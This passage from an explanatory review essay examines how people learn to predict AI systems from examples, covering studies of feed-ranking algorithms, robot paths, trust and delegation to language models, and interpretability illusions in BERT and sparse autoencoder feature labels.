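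About 8 per cent of participants, or roughly 100 people, scored at least 80 per cent (24 of the 30 test questions) with a rule that matched the real one weakly or not at all. That is too many to explain by lucky guessing. Someone who guesses has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of scoring that high, so about one person in a group of 1,250 guessers would.

They could do this because of how the researchers selected the posts. For each algorithm, they ranked the whole collection and divided it into eight equal groups. The exposure feed's high-ranked posts came from the top eighth and its low-ranked posts from the bottom eighth, and every practice and test question paired one post from each of these two groups. If the top posts in this collection happened to be shorter than the bottom ones, they were shorter in all three phases.

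Someone who follows a wrong rule on such a test will score, on average, the percentage of pairs in the pool on which the rule and the algorithm agree. If the algorithm ranks the shorter post higher in 87 per cent of pairs, someone who always picks the shorter post will average 87 per cent, whether the test has 30 questions or 3,000. A longer test would rule out luck as the explanation for her score, but it would not reveal that her rule was wrong.

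Popowski and colleagues calculated this agreement for many rules. These are some of the highest figures:

| What the algorithm used | A different rule | Pairs on which they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | Replies, retweets or views | 100% |
| Writing quality | Least toxic first | 85% |
| Factual tone | Least toxic first | 77% |
| Focus on achievement | Least toxic first | 76% |
| Most recent | Right-wing posts first | 72% |

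Someone who thought that the likes algorithm counted replies would have got every question right. Popowski and colleagues wanted to measure whether people could anticipate an algorithm's behaviour, and the reply rule predicts this perfectly for posts like those in the questions. But it will fail on a post that gets hundreds of angry replies and hardly any likes, so the mistake matters if people need to predict how the algorithm treats such posts.

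The overlap also complicates the main result. Writing quality was one of the five algorithms that met all three criteria, and people predicted it well, but far fewer described it correctly than described the other four. Some may have predicted it well by marking down toxic posts. Familiar concepts tend to be correlated, so people can often predict an algorithm based on one of them without identifying which one it uses.

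Comparing only the extremes also made the task easier. Real feeds contain many posts that an algorithm rates almost equally, and even a good approximation of its rule may put those in the wrong order.

Engineers face the same problem when they test machine learning systems. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) describes the standard method, which is to test a system on new examples from the same source as its training data. Systems can pass by using correlations that hold only in that source, so researchers increasingly use test examples from a meaningfully different one. They still have to choose which source to use, because every correlation fails somewhere and no one could find a rule that works everywhere.

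Popowski and colleagues came close to a transfer test when they investigated the likes-divided-by-views ranking. Many people had predicted the ranking well while describing quite different rules, and simulations showed that those rules could account for the high scores. The researchers then ran another preregistered study using posts chosen so that these rules no longer correlated with the ranking, and accuracy fell. This is good evidence that surface patterns had raised the original scores. But the researchers do not report teaching people on one set of posts and testing them on the other, so the study doesn't show what happens when a surface pattern someone has already settled on stops working.

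Other limits of the main experiment make it hard to say how well people would predict a real feed. They would have weeks to study it and could discuss it with other users, which might help. But the algorithm might change in that time and would probably be personalised, unlike the fixed, non-personalised ones in the experiment. The experiment also kept to one topic, which probably made differences in tone easier to spot than in a feed that mixes politics, sport and holiday photographs.

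### Scoring the predictions

Marking predictions as right or wrong suited a choice between two posts from opposite ends of a ranking, because every mistake was about equally bad. It discarded much more information in the board-game study by Koujalgi and colleagues. Hardly anyone correctly predicted the program's second move, but 62 per cent of people chose the same wrong square, which the program rated among its best four options out of 36. Right/wrong marking gives these people the same score as someone who picked the worst square.

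Koujalgi and colleagues propose three ways to give partial credit:

- **Loss in value** is the program's rating of the move it made minus its rating of the move the person predicted. The ratings here were the program's estimated chance of winning minus its chance of losing.
- **Loss in rank** is how many places below the program's choice the predicted move came in its own ordering.
- **Rank overlap** compares the program's ordering of the moves with the order in which a group of people voted for them, on a scale from 0 to 1.

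Value and rank can give different impressions of the same mistake. The program rated its best move at 0.2118 and its second best at 0.2009 for the first prediction, and at 0.2438 and 0.2011 for the second. Someone who picked the second-best move was off by one rank both times, but by 0.011 in value the first time and 0.043 the second. The program's first decision was almost a tie, so a person could understand the program well and still guess wrong.

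Partial credit made only a small difference to the results. Eight groups of participants saw different combinations of three charts explaining the program's ratings, or no charts. When predictions were marked right or wrong, there were no significant differences between the groups. Scoring them by loss in rank produced one, and the researchers acknowledge that this was all their methods added. On the first move, people who saw a particular pair of charts made worse predictions than the others. Because there were several moves and measures to test, a single result of this strength (p = 0.04) could be chance. The researchers also rescored an older experiment, in which 124 people predicted 14 decisions with four options each, and again found no differences.

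Partial credit can also reward belief projection. A program that plays well gives high ratings to good moves, so a decent player who ignores the program and predicts what he would do himself will still earn plenty of credit. Almost everyone predicted the fourth move correctly because it won the game, which shows that they understood the game but not that they had learned anything about this program.

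Studies of simulated robots use a similar measure called regret. Participants predict a robot's whole path across a grid, and regret is the difference between the total reward the robot would collect on its best path and on the path they predicted. A path with one wasted step therefore counts as a smaller mistake than one through mud, which loses more reward. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) used regret to compare ways of teaching 206 people, and found a 43 per cent difference between the best and worst. But finer scoring cannot make up for a small sample. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) scored 39 people on both regret and right/wrong marking, because right/wrong marking alone might be too coarse, and found no significant difference between teaching methods on either measure.

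These scores don't show whether someone predicted well for the wrong reason. Popowski and colleagues could tell because they asked people to describe the rules they used. Without her description, the woman who ranked by length would have looked like one of the few people who understood her algorithm. But such descriptions are often vague, and people may not know what they relied on.

### Tests in new situations

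Experiments with robots usually test people on layouts they have not seen, but using a new layout is not enough to test transfer. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), 216 people watched a robot cross small grids and then predicted its path through new ones. They predicted the whole path correctly on 86 per cent of easy layouts, 71 per cent of medium ones and 40 per cent of hard ones. A layout was hard if few of the beliefs a person might still hold after watching the robot would lead to the right answer. On an easy layout, a rough idea of how much the robot avoids mud is enough to predict its path.

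This is a good way to find out how precisely people have learned a rule, but it shows little about surface patterns, because the researchers had told participants in advance which features affected the robot's choices. Participants only had to work out how much each feature mattered. In the loan example, the equivalent would be telling the observer that the bank considers income and debt but not age.

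The "inverse reinforcement learning" of the title means working out from a robot's behaviour what it gets rewarded for. To find out whether people do this, Narayan asked 25 participants to explain their predictions. Fifteen mainly discussed costs and rewards, while two mainly copied what they had seen the robot do before. Those who reasoned about rewards did better than most of the others, both immediately and in a second test a day or so later. Copying earlier moves should fail in a new situation, but two people are too few to show that it does.

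*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) reports a small transfer test. The researchers trained a program to reach a goal in a grid of four connected rooms, always starting from the same room. Participants recruited online watched ten videos of the program. They then saw it start from a different room, where it usually failed, and chose which of three videos showed what it did next. One of the two false videos showed a program that always reached the goal, and the other showed one that failed in a visibly different way.

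Ten people who had watched randomly chosen runs from the original room were right 4 per cent of the time. Another ten, who had seen the program start from places all over the grid, were right 36 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have been right a third of the time, so the first group must have been making the same mistake consistently. They most likely expected the program to succeed, as it had in the videos. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed a program that did well in one situation would do well everywhere.

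This looks like overfitting to a local pattern. In the runs people saw, the program reached its goal because of where it started, and they predicted the same result where that condition no longer held. But people may have expected a computer program to be competent before they watched anything, and no group made predictions without seeing the videos. Frost and colleagues also did not test people on new runs from the original room, so it isn't clear that they had learned to predict the program even there. In a second task, other participants predicted only whether a program would succeed or fail from each of the four rooms. They were right between 63 and 69 per cent of the time, and groups that had seen different kinds of examples did not differ significantly.

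A stronger experiment would give the same people both kinds of test. Researchers could adapt the feed study by showing people posts in which shorter ones usually rank higher, then testing them on some pairs from the same pool and some in which the longer post ranks higher. Someone who relied on length would do well on the first set and get nearly all of the second set wrong.

The experiment would also need a group told the real rule, because examples do not always give people enough information to predict what a system will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) explains that an AI system's behaviour in one setting may be consistent with several internal models of the world, which lead to different decisions elsewhere. If people who knew the rule predicted the new cases easily and people who had seen only examples did not, the examples either did not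 make the rule clear or led people to the wrong one. Comparing the predictions of the examples-only group with those of people who had seen no examples would show whether the examples had misled them.

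## Studies of where people expect an AI system to succeed

In the feed and robot experiments, people predicted what a system would do, but someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot about their taxes needs to predict whether its answer will be right. Nobody can try a general-purpose system on every task, so people ask it a few questions and use the answers to judge what else to trust it with.

### How one answer changes expectations

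Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, describe this judgement with a "human generalization function", which gives a person's belief that a system will answer one question correctly after they have seen its answer to another. Someone might give a chatbot a 60 per cent chance of answering a physics question correctly. If they then watched it solve an algebra problem, they might raise that to 75 per cent, a change of 15 percentage points.

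These beliefs affect how well a system performs in use, because people delegate the questions they think it can answer. An ordinary benchmark has a fixed set of questions. Vafa and colleagues instead weight each question by how often people would give it to the system:

Performance in use = the sum, over all questions, of (the question's share of everything delegated × 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong)

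On this measure, a stronger model can do worse than a weaker one. In their example, two models can do arithmetic and neither can do single-variable calculus, but the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus. People correctly work out that the weaker model can only do arithmetic. They wrongly conclude that the stronger one can do all three, as a student who had mastered multivariable calculus could. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind:

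| | Arithmetic | Single-variable calculus | Multivariable calculus | What people delegate | Performance in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 100 right | 0 right | 0 right | Arithmetic | 100 of 100 (100%) |
| Stronger model | 100 right | 0 right | 100 right | All three | 200 of 300 (67%) |

Vafa and colleagues prove that whenever one model gets right everything that another does, and neither is always right or always wrong, some pattern of delegation will produce such a reversal.

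The stronger model gave twice as many correct answers, which the percentages don't show. If a right answer is worth $1 and a wrong one costs $c, the stronger model earns 200 − 100c dollars and the weaker model earns 100. People are therefore worse off with the stronger model only if a mistake costs more than a right answer is worth, as it might in medicine.

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to measure how people generalise. Participants judged how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then judged again. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and ranged from law to logic puzzles. The survey produced 18,972 of these before-and-after judgements.

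For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. The researchers trained a small language model called BERT to find pairs that would change them, and used it to choose most of the later questions. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a formula based only on whether the first answer was right. People therefore generalise in fairly consistent ways, which depend on what the questions are about.

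People also seem to react more strongly to errors than to correct answers. For 10,000 random pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average chance of 0.46 that a person would change their mind after a wrong answer, compared with 0.32 after a right one. The survey responses showed the same tendency. In one example, a correct answer to a simple question about colour would hardly affect what people expected on a difficult chemistry question, while a wrong answer probably would.

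Finally, Vafa and colleagues tested whether eight language models from 2023 succeeded where people would expect them to. They used BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs. A model scored well if the predicted belief was high for questions it answered correctly and low for those it got wrong. They varied how much the wrong answers counted, to represent people who would delegate a question only if they were at least 50, 90, 95 or 99 per cent sure of the answer. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored highest at the 50 per cent threshold (0.569) and lowest at 99 per cent (0.379).

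The second result shows that people would be about as overconfident about GPT-4's mistakes as about a weak model's, not that GPT-4 would do the most damage. Scores at the strictest threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. A wrong answer there counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score is almost exactly one minus people's average belief that a model would be right, on the questions it got wrong. That belief was a little over 60 per cent for all eight models. The score also does not reflect that GPT-4 makes fewer mistakes.

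### Expecting AI to find the same things hard

People misjudge AI systems partly because they expect a system to struggle with whatever humans find difficult. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) call this human projection in *Human Learning about AI*. In their model, people assume that a system has a single level of ability and that tasks that are harder for humans are also harder for the system.

These assumptions determine how much people learn from each answer. Suppose someone thinks a system is equally likely to be able or weak. She expects an able system to solve 95 per cent of easy problems and 60 per cent of hard ones, and a weak system to solve 80 and 10 per cent. By Bayes' rule, one result changes her view as follows:

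| What she sees | Chance that the system is able |
|---|---|
| It solves an easy problem | 54% |
| It solves a hard problem | 86% |
| It fails a hard problem | 31% |
| It fails an easy problem | 20% |

It is sensible to lower your estimate of a student's ability more when they fail an easy problem than when they fail a hard one, and exam designers use similar models. But if an AI system is as likely to fail an easy problem as a hard one, people should react to both failures in the same way.

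Dreyfuss and Raux compared ChatGPT's performance on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test with people's predictions of it. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. In August 2023, ChatGPT (version 3.5) solved 82 per cent of the problems, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found them. The researchers then paid 911 people to try ten problems each and estimate ChatGPT's chance of solving them. The estimates were about 90 per cent for the easiest problems and 65 per cent for the hardest, so people overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

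For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants' estimates of ChatGPT's chance of solving it fell by 3.2 points. In a separate group of 222 people, who estimated another person's chances, the drop was about 6.5 points. The smaller drop for ChatGPT might mean that people only partly treat it like a person, or that they reason about it in the same way but assume it is good at mathematics. The latter explanation fits the results for the tenth of the separate group who were most optimistic about others, whose estimates fell by only 3.5 points.

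The researchers next showed people one of ChatGPT's results and asked them to revise an estimate. As the model predicts, success on a hard problem raised estimates more than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy problem lowered them more than failure on a hard one. The effect of difficulty was about half as large after failures as after successes.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether experience would correct these beliefs. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to an AI or a random person and saw whether their choice succeeded. Half were grade-school problems, which people solved 78 per cent of the time, and half were high-school problems, which people solved 23 per cent of the time. The AI solved 66 per cent of each kind, so the best policy was to use it only for the high-school problems. Some participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers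 that appeared as if typed, while others saw it presented as a "black box".

At the end, 34 per cent of those who had worked with Morgan chose the AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15 per cent of those who had worked with the black box. Only 55 per cent of the Morgan group chose the best policy, compared with 73 per cent of the black-box group. The groups were small, with 59 and 58 people respectively. In an earlier sample of 309 people, those who worked with the black box also overused the AI less, but they did not make good choices more often. The researchers attributed this to people misjudging which problems were hard, so they labelled the difficulty more clearly the second time.

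The results don't fit the strongest version of the theory, in which people fully project human difficulty onto AI. If they did, they would expect an AI that did better than people on one kind of problem to do better on the other too, and nobody would settle on using it for only one. More than half of the Morgan group did. However, someone who gives up on an AI early may never find out what it is good at, because they no longer see its answers.

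### Strange mistakes and easy mistakes

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment on a different kind of projection, using Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. People have checked Dewey's answers, but it sometimes misinterprets the question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one, or recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake.

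Researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real conversations with a chatbot called Dewey, three of which had gone well and two badly. For the bad conversations, half the participants saw failures that other parents had rated as understandable, and half saw equally useless answers that seemed bizarre. People's estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80 per cent more after the bizarre answers than after the understandable ones. Those who saw the bizarre answers were also less likely to ask for a link to the chatbot (39 per cent against 49 per cent) and to use it in the next three weeks (1.3 per cent against 3.3 per cent, or about six people against 15). So how humanlike a mistake seems can affect whether people use a system, but the experiment did not vary how hard the questions were.

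A later experiment did vary difficulty, and found less than its designers expected. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The researchers had registered a prediction that failures on easy diagrams would put people off using the tool more than failures on complex ones.

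The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But people who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, and those who had seen it fail on hard ones bid 25, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.16). Failures on easy diagrams also slightly lowered people's general expectations of how useful AI would be to them.

This result does not refute Dreyfuss and Raux. Anthis and colleagues designed their study to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so they could have missed a smaller one. Bids were also not very sensitive to errors. If the tool performs as it did before, five errors in ten instead of one lowers the expected reward by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents. People also judged different things in the two experiments: how likely a system was to solve a particular problem, and how much a chance to use it was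 worth.

Anthis and colleagues suggest as another explanation that people don't mind odd abilities if the pattern is clear. For example, people know what a calculator can do, even though it is nothing like a person. In their study, participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, so the failures came together and were easy to notice. In Dreyfuss and Raux's test of revised estimates, by contrast, people saw a single result and had to infer the rest from what they already believed.

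### Expecting an AI to be equally good at everything

People also expect an AI's abilities to vary less across topics than a person's. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an AI. The researchers chose language models that had scored about as well as the human partners on each topic, so any difference between the estimates for AI and human partners came from what people believed about AI.

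Participants who never learned the real scores expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did, compared with 0.8 more for a human partner. The two-thirds of participants who saw the real scores after every set revised their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets, but even after all 16 they did not know how good the AI was at each topic. Their estimates for different topics were too close together, and more closely linked than those for a human partner. When a weak AI did worse than expected in the first round, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, which they had already been underestimating.

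*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) similarly reports that participants carried expectations from their most recent task over to a new one. They seemed to form one overall impression of the AI.

This appears to conflict with Vafa and colleagues' finding that most answers do not change people's beliefs about other questions. If people thought an AI was equally good at everything, any answer should change their beliefs about every other question. But a single answer is weak evidence, and people may ignore it even if they would respond to a score out of 12. Kelly and colleagues also found that a statistical model with a separate ability for each topic fitted people's estimates better than one with a single ability. People expect an AI to be better at some topics than others, but they expect smaller differences than there really are.

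In the trivia study, when people thought they had done badly on a set, they lowered their estimate for a human partner but barely changed it for the AI, so they were not projecting their own performance onto the AI. They could still have assumed, as Dreyfuss and Raux describe, that problems that are hard for people are hard for an AI, because someone can think a problem is hard for people in general whatever they scored themselves.

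### Which errors people can learn to expect

Some patterns of failure are easier to learn than others. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this with a game in which workers checked objects on an assembly line for defects. An AI called Marvin gave advice on each object. Accepting the advice earned workers 4 cents if it was right and lost them 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead press a button that gave the correct answer but earned them nothing. They couldn't judge the objects themselves, so they could only make money by learning Marvin's error boundary, the division between the cases it got right and those it got wrong.

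Bansal and colleagues varied the boundary in three ways:

- **Simplicity.** Workers earned more when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles.
- **Number of features.** They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, even if Marvin's errors depended on only some of them.
- **Consistency.** They learned the boundary if Marvin failed on 70 or 85 per cent of one kind of object and never on others, though more slowly than if it always failed on that kind. When it failed on 85 per cent of that kind and 15 per cent of everything else, only about half of their choices were right, and they hardly improved.

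Extra features may do harm because they increase the number of rules that could explain a mistake. Suppose Marvin's first mistake is on a small red circle. It might fail on small objects, red objects, circles, objects with a particular pair of these features, or only small red circles, which makes seven possible rules. With d features there are 2^d − 1 possible rules, so six features allow 63. Later cases will rule out most of them, but only if the worker remembers those cases.

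The last result is harder to interpret, because the game gave workers little reason to learn an inconsistent boundary. When Marvin was right 85 per cent of the time outside its weak spot, accepting its advice there earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when it was always right. A cautious worker who never accepted would have lost little. Bansal and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to screen out people who weren't trying, so their results may make learning look easier than it is.

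One worker received advice from Marvin, an AI system that failed on small circles of any colour. She first lost money on a small red circle and learned to reject Marvin's advice on those. She then lost more on small blue circles, learned to reject its advice on those too, and later made another mistake on a red one. After about 45 rounds, she worked out that colour didn't matter.

### Overfitting or assumptions about people

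The assembly-line worker overfitted, because she based her rule on colour, a surface pattern in the first mistake she saw. The rule fitted that case but failed on the next small blue circle. Marvin was artificial and she had no reason to expect trouble with red objects, so the rule must have come from the cases. She also dropped it with experience, as we would expect with overfitting when new cases contradict a rule. But the researchers chose her as an illustration, and they do not report how many others did the same.

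The other errors come mainly from what people believed beforehand. Before Dreyfuss and Raux's participants had seen ChatGPT attempt any test problems, they expected it to do better on those that humans find easier, so they could not have overfitted to its answers. Kelly and colleagues' participants also began with high expectations across several topics. In the assignment experiment, Morgan and the black box had the same success rates, yet people reached different conclusions about them. The name and logo could affect only what people assumed and which results they chose to see.

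Vafa and colleagues' survey falls in between. People changed their expectations after seeing a single answer, which is very little evidence. But they used what they knew about people to decide which other questions that answer was relevant to. Someone who understands chemistry probably understands metabolism, and BERT predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would lower people's expectations about metabolism. When people generalize wrongly in this way, it is usually because they assumed that knowledge goes together in an AI as it does in a human, not because they picked up an accidental pattern.

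This differs from belief projection, which concerns how a system will judge rather than how well it will perform. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) provides evidence of something similar to belief projection for choices. People's predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer to the choices people made than to those GPT-4o made.

Human difficulty is often a reasonable guide to where an AI system will succeed. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models predicted the results of scientific experiments better when human experts had rated those results as easier and more feasible to predict. The models' own confidence did not indicate whether they were right. However, some systems' abilities don't follow human difficulty, and users cannot easily tell in advance when that is the case.

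### Uneven abilities in 2026

Language models have improved greatly since these experiments, but their abilities are still uneven by human standards. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

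The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time, but their chance of getting all four variants of a question right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row, averaged 85.8 per cent. For one of the other models, it was 18.6 per cent. The models would do better on everyday questions, because the team kept only questions that at least one model failed while they were writing the test. Individual people solved 91 per cent of the original questions, one from each group, but nobody tested whether they would be as inconsistent as the models.

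Vafa and colleagues had seen the same kind of failure in Llama-2, a 2023 model, which correctly tracked footballers swapping positions in one question but got an almost identical question wrong. With today's models, a user who sees a correct answer and expects another on a similar question will usually be right. The mistakes these models still make are hard to learn from because they are rare. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time, someone who asks it 20 questions has a 54 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes.

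The mistakes must be concentrated on particular questions, because a model with 97 per cent accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 61 per cent of the time if its mistakes fell at random. Nearly three-quarters of the mistakes were failures of visual perception. A user could guard against many of them by checking anything a model reads from a picture, a rule as simple as the ones workers learned in Bansal and colleagues' study.

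Without such a rule, people may never suspect a problem, because a model's other work gives no sign of it. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models on 85 simple visual questions, on which three people averaged 96.1 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored 10.6 per cent, and Claude Fable 5, which does very well on reasoning and coding tests, scored 3.5 per cent. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses a similar gap in language, known as "potemkin understanding". A model may correctly define a concept such as metaphor but fail to recognise examples of it, even though a person who could define it would find this easy.

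*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if people can't tell where it is reliable. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues suggest introducing people to an AI's strengths and weaknesses before they work with it, since feedback on its scores was not enough.

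## Specialists who name a model's internal features from examples

Researchers who study language models also draw rules from examples, often about a model's internals. Inside a model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers. Each position in the list is a neuron, and the number there is its activation. Neurons come without labels, so researchers run many texts through the model, sort the texts by one neuron's activation, read the top ten or so and name the neuron after what those have in common. If all ten are about cooking, they might call it the cooking neuron.

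Such a label is a mental model of a small part of the system. It predicts that new texts about cooking will activate the neuron and that other texts will not. Researchers rarely have an opinion about what a particular neuron ought to do, so their mistakes are unlikely to come from belief projection and more likely to come from overfitting.

### The illusion in BERT

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe how they were nearly misled by a neuron in BERT, the small language model that Vafa and colleagues later used to predict people's beliefs. BERT's final layer turns a sentence into 768 numbers. When the researchers ran questions from Quora through the model, the ones that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. The neuron seemed to detect song titles. The researchers then ran the same model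 on other collections of text.

| Collection | Sentences | What the top sentences for neuron 221 had in common |
|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 164,246 | They ask about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | They open with a date and report an event |
| Online novels | 198,085 | Someone takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

To find out how common this was, the researchers added a fourth collection, 203,736 extracts from Wikipedia, and picked more neurons at random. For comparison, they also ranked sentences along random directions, using a randomly weighted sum of all 768 numbers. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences and noted any property that at least three of the sentences shared. They knew which collection the set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or chosen at random.

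| How the ten sentences were selected | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| Top-ranked for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 |
| At random | 4 of 29 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

The top sentences did resemble one another, and about seven in ten fitted the pattern annotators named. But the pattern tended to change with the collection, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Someone who expected neuron 221 to pick out song titles, for example, would have been wrong about the novels. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern was no evidence that BERT used that neuron for anything in particular. The sample was small, and nobody used the labels to predict activations on new sentences.

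Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. It represents each sentence as a point in a space with 768 dimensions, with similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest out in a given direction are often neighbours, so they look alike whatever the direction represents. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the group found furthest out differs between collections. Some of the patterns may also have been imaginary. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, and another found 40 in 25 sets.

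A few odd sentences also ranked in the top ten for many neurons. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric did so for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1 per cent of Quora questions filled 48 per cent of all top-ten places. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed these outliers.

They distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics:

- **A global concept direction** leads to more and more mathematical sentences from any starting point, in any collection.
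- **A dataset-level concept direction** does so only within the region that one collection occupies.
- **A local concept** is a cluster of mathematical sentences, with no direction along which they become steadily more common.

Ten top sentences from one collection could look the same in all three cases, but only a global direction justifies a general label. To look for such directions, the researchers divided each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 words appeared in each group. A word's frequency would rise or fall steadily across five groups by chance one time in 60 (2/5!), or 1.7 per cent. Within a single collection, this happened for 23 to 30 per cent of pairs of a neuron and a word. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9 per cent of pairs, although chance alone would almost never produce that. BERT therefore has some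 global directions, but most regularities that a researcher could find in one collection do not hold in the others. (Researchers have called other results interpretability illusions too, and dispute some of them.)

### What the top of the list leaves out

The top ten sentences would be a biased sample even if the collection were perfectly varied. They show what the strongest activations have in common, but a prediction must also cover weak activations and sentences that do not activate the neuron. Suppose a collection includes 2,000 questions about songs. A neuron activates on 1,000 sentences in the collection, and 100 of these are questions about songs, including the ten that activate it most strongly. A researcher who reads only those ten will find that the label "questions about songs" fits them all. But the label fits only 10 per cent of the sentences that activate the neuron, and only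 5 per cent of the questions about songs activate it.

Researchers can expose such a label by using it to predict activations on texts that played no part in choosing it. If some of these texts activate the neuron only weakly, they will show that the label is too narrow. Random texts that do not activate the neuron are an easy test, because few of them will be about songs and almost any label will rule them out. A much harder test uses near-misses, which fit the label, or nearly fit it, but leave the neuron inactive. They serve the same purpose as the young engineer on a high salary in the loan example. *From Input to Output* (2026) scores a label by checking both that texts within its scope activate the feature and that similar texts outside it do not.

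Held-out texts from the same source are not enough to test a label. More Quora questions would probably have supported the song label for neuron 221, just as new pairs from the same pool of posts rewarded surface patterns in the feed experiment.

### Testing labels in newer models

Most recent work labels features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a single idea. The list can contain millions of features, which Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) point out is too many for people to label. In the automated method they present in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, a language model reads texts that activate a feature and describes what they share. They then score the description by forward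 simulation, with a language model instead of a person using it to predict which new texts activate the feature.

These scores fall considerably when the non-activating texts are near-misses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on 100 randomly chosen features from each of eight language models. The score was the chance that the judge would rate an activating text above a non-activating one, so guessing would earn 0.5. Scores averaged 0.79 when the non-activating texts were random and 0.68 when they activated a similar feature instead. The drop removed about two-fifths of the judge's advantage over guessing.

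A label can also fail because researchers compared two groups of texts that differ in more than one way. Some researchers had identified "reasoning features", which activate more on text that works through a problem step by step than on other text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of these features responded to the wording typical of such text. They took the 100 strongest candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the words or phrases most associated with each feature into ordinary web text. Depending on the combination, between 45 and 90 per cent of the features became more active.

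Ma and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples to 248 features that had passed this test in Gemma 3 and a DeepSeek model. For each feature, Gemini wrote text without reasoning that might activate it, and paraphrased reasoning in ways that might not activate it. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. One activated strongly on advice about packing china, because it responded to descriptions of handling things "separately" or "individually". It did not activate on a paraphrased calculation of the time between half past ten and noon.

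Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, so a feature that tracked reasoning most of the time could still have failed the test. Some paraphrases also seem to have lost the reasoning, such as one that mentions shortcuts for multiplying large numbers but doesn't multiply any. Even so, Gemini usually needed only one or two rounds, so the counterexamples were not hard to find.

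Other labels look right to people even when the feature does not behave as they would expect. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features in Gemma 2 by having a language model write ten new texts for each, resembling those that had activated it. Of 1,347 features whose descriptions scored highly (at least 0.9), 82 (6 per cent) activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (2 per cent) on a fifth or fewer. These percentages are low, but the researchers had already excluded most features, including rare ones and those that needed a long context.

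They also checked whether the new texts had failed to activate a feature because they were unlike its known examples. Annotators compared texts with those examples without knowing where each text came from. The annotators rated 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its examples, against 83 per cent of the texts that did activate it. They could see what the examples had in common, but that was not enough to predict which texts would activate the feature.

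### Automated labellers

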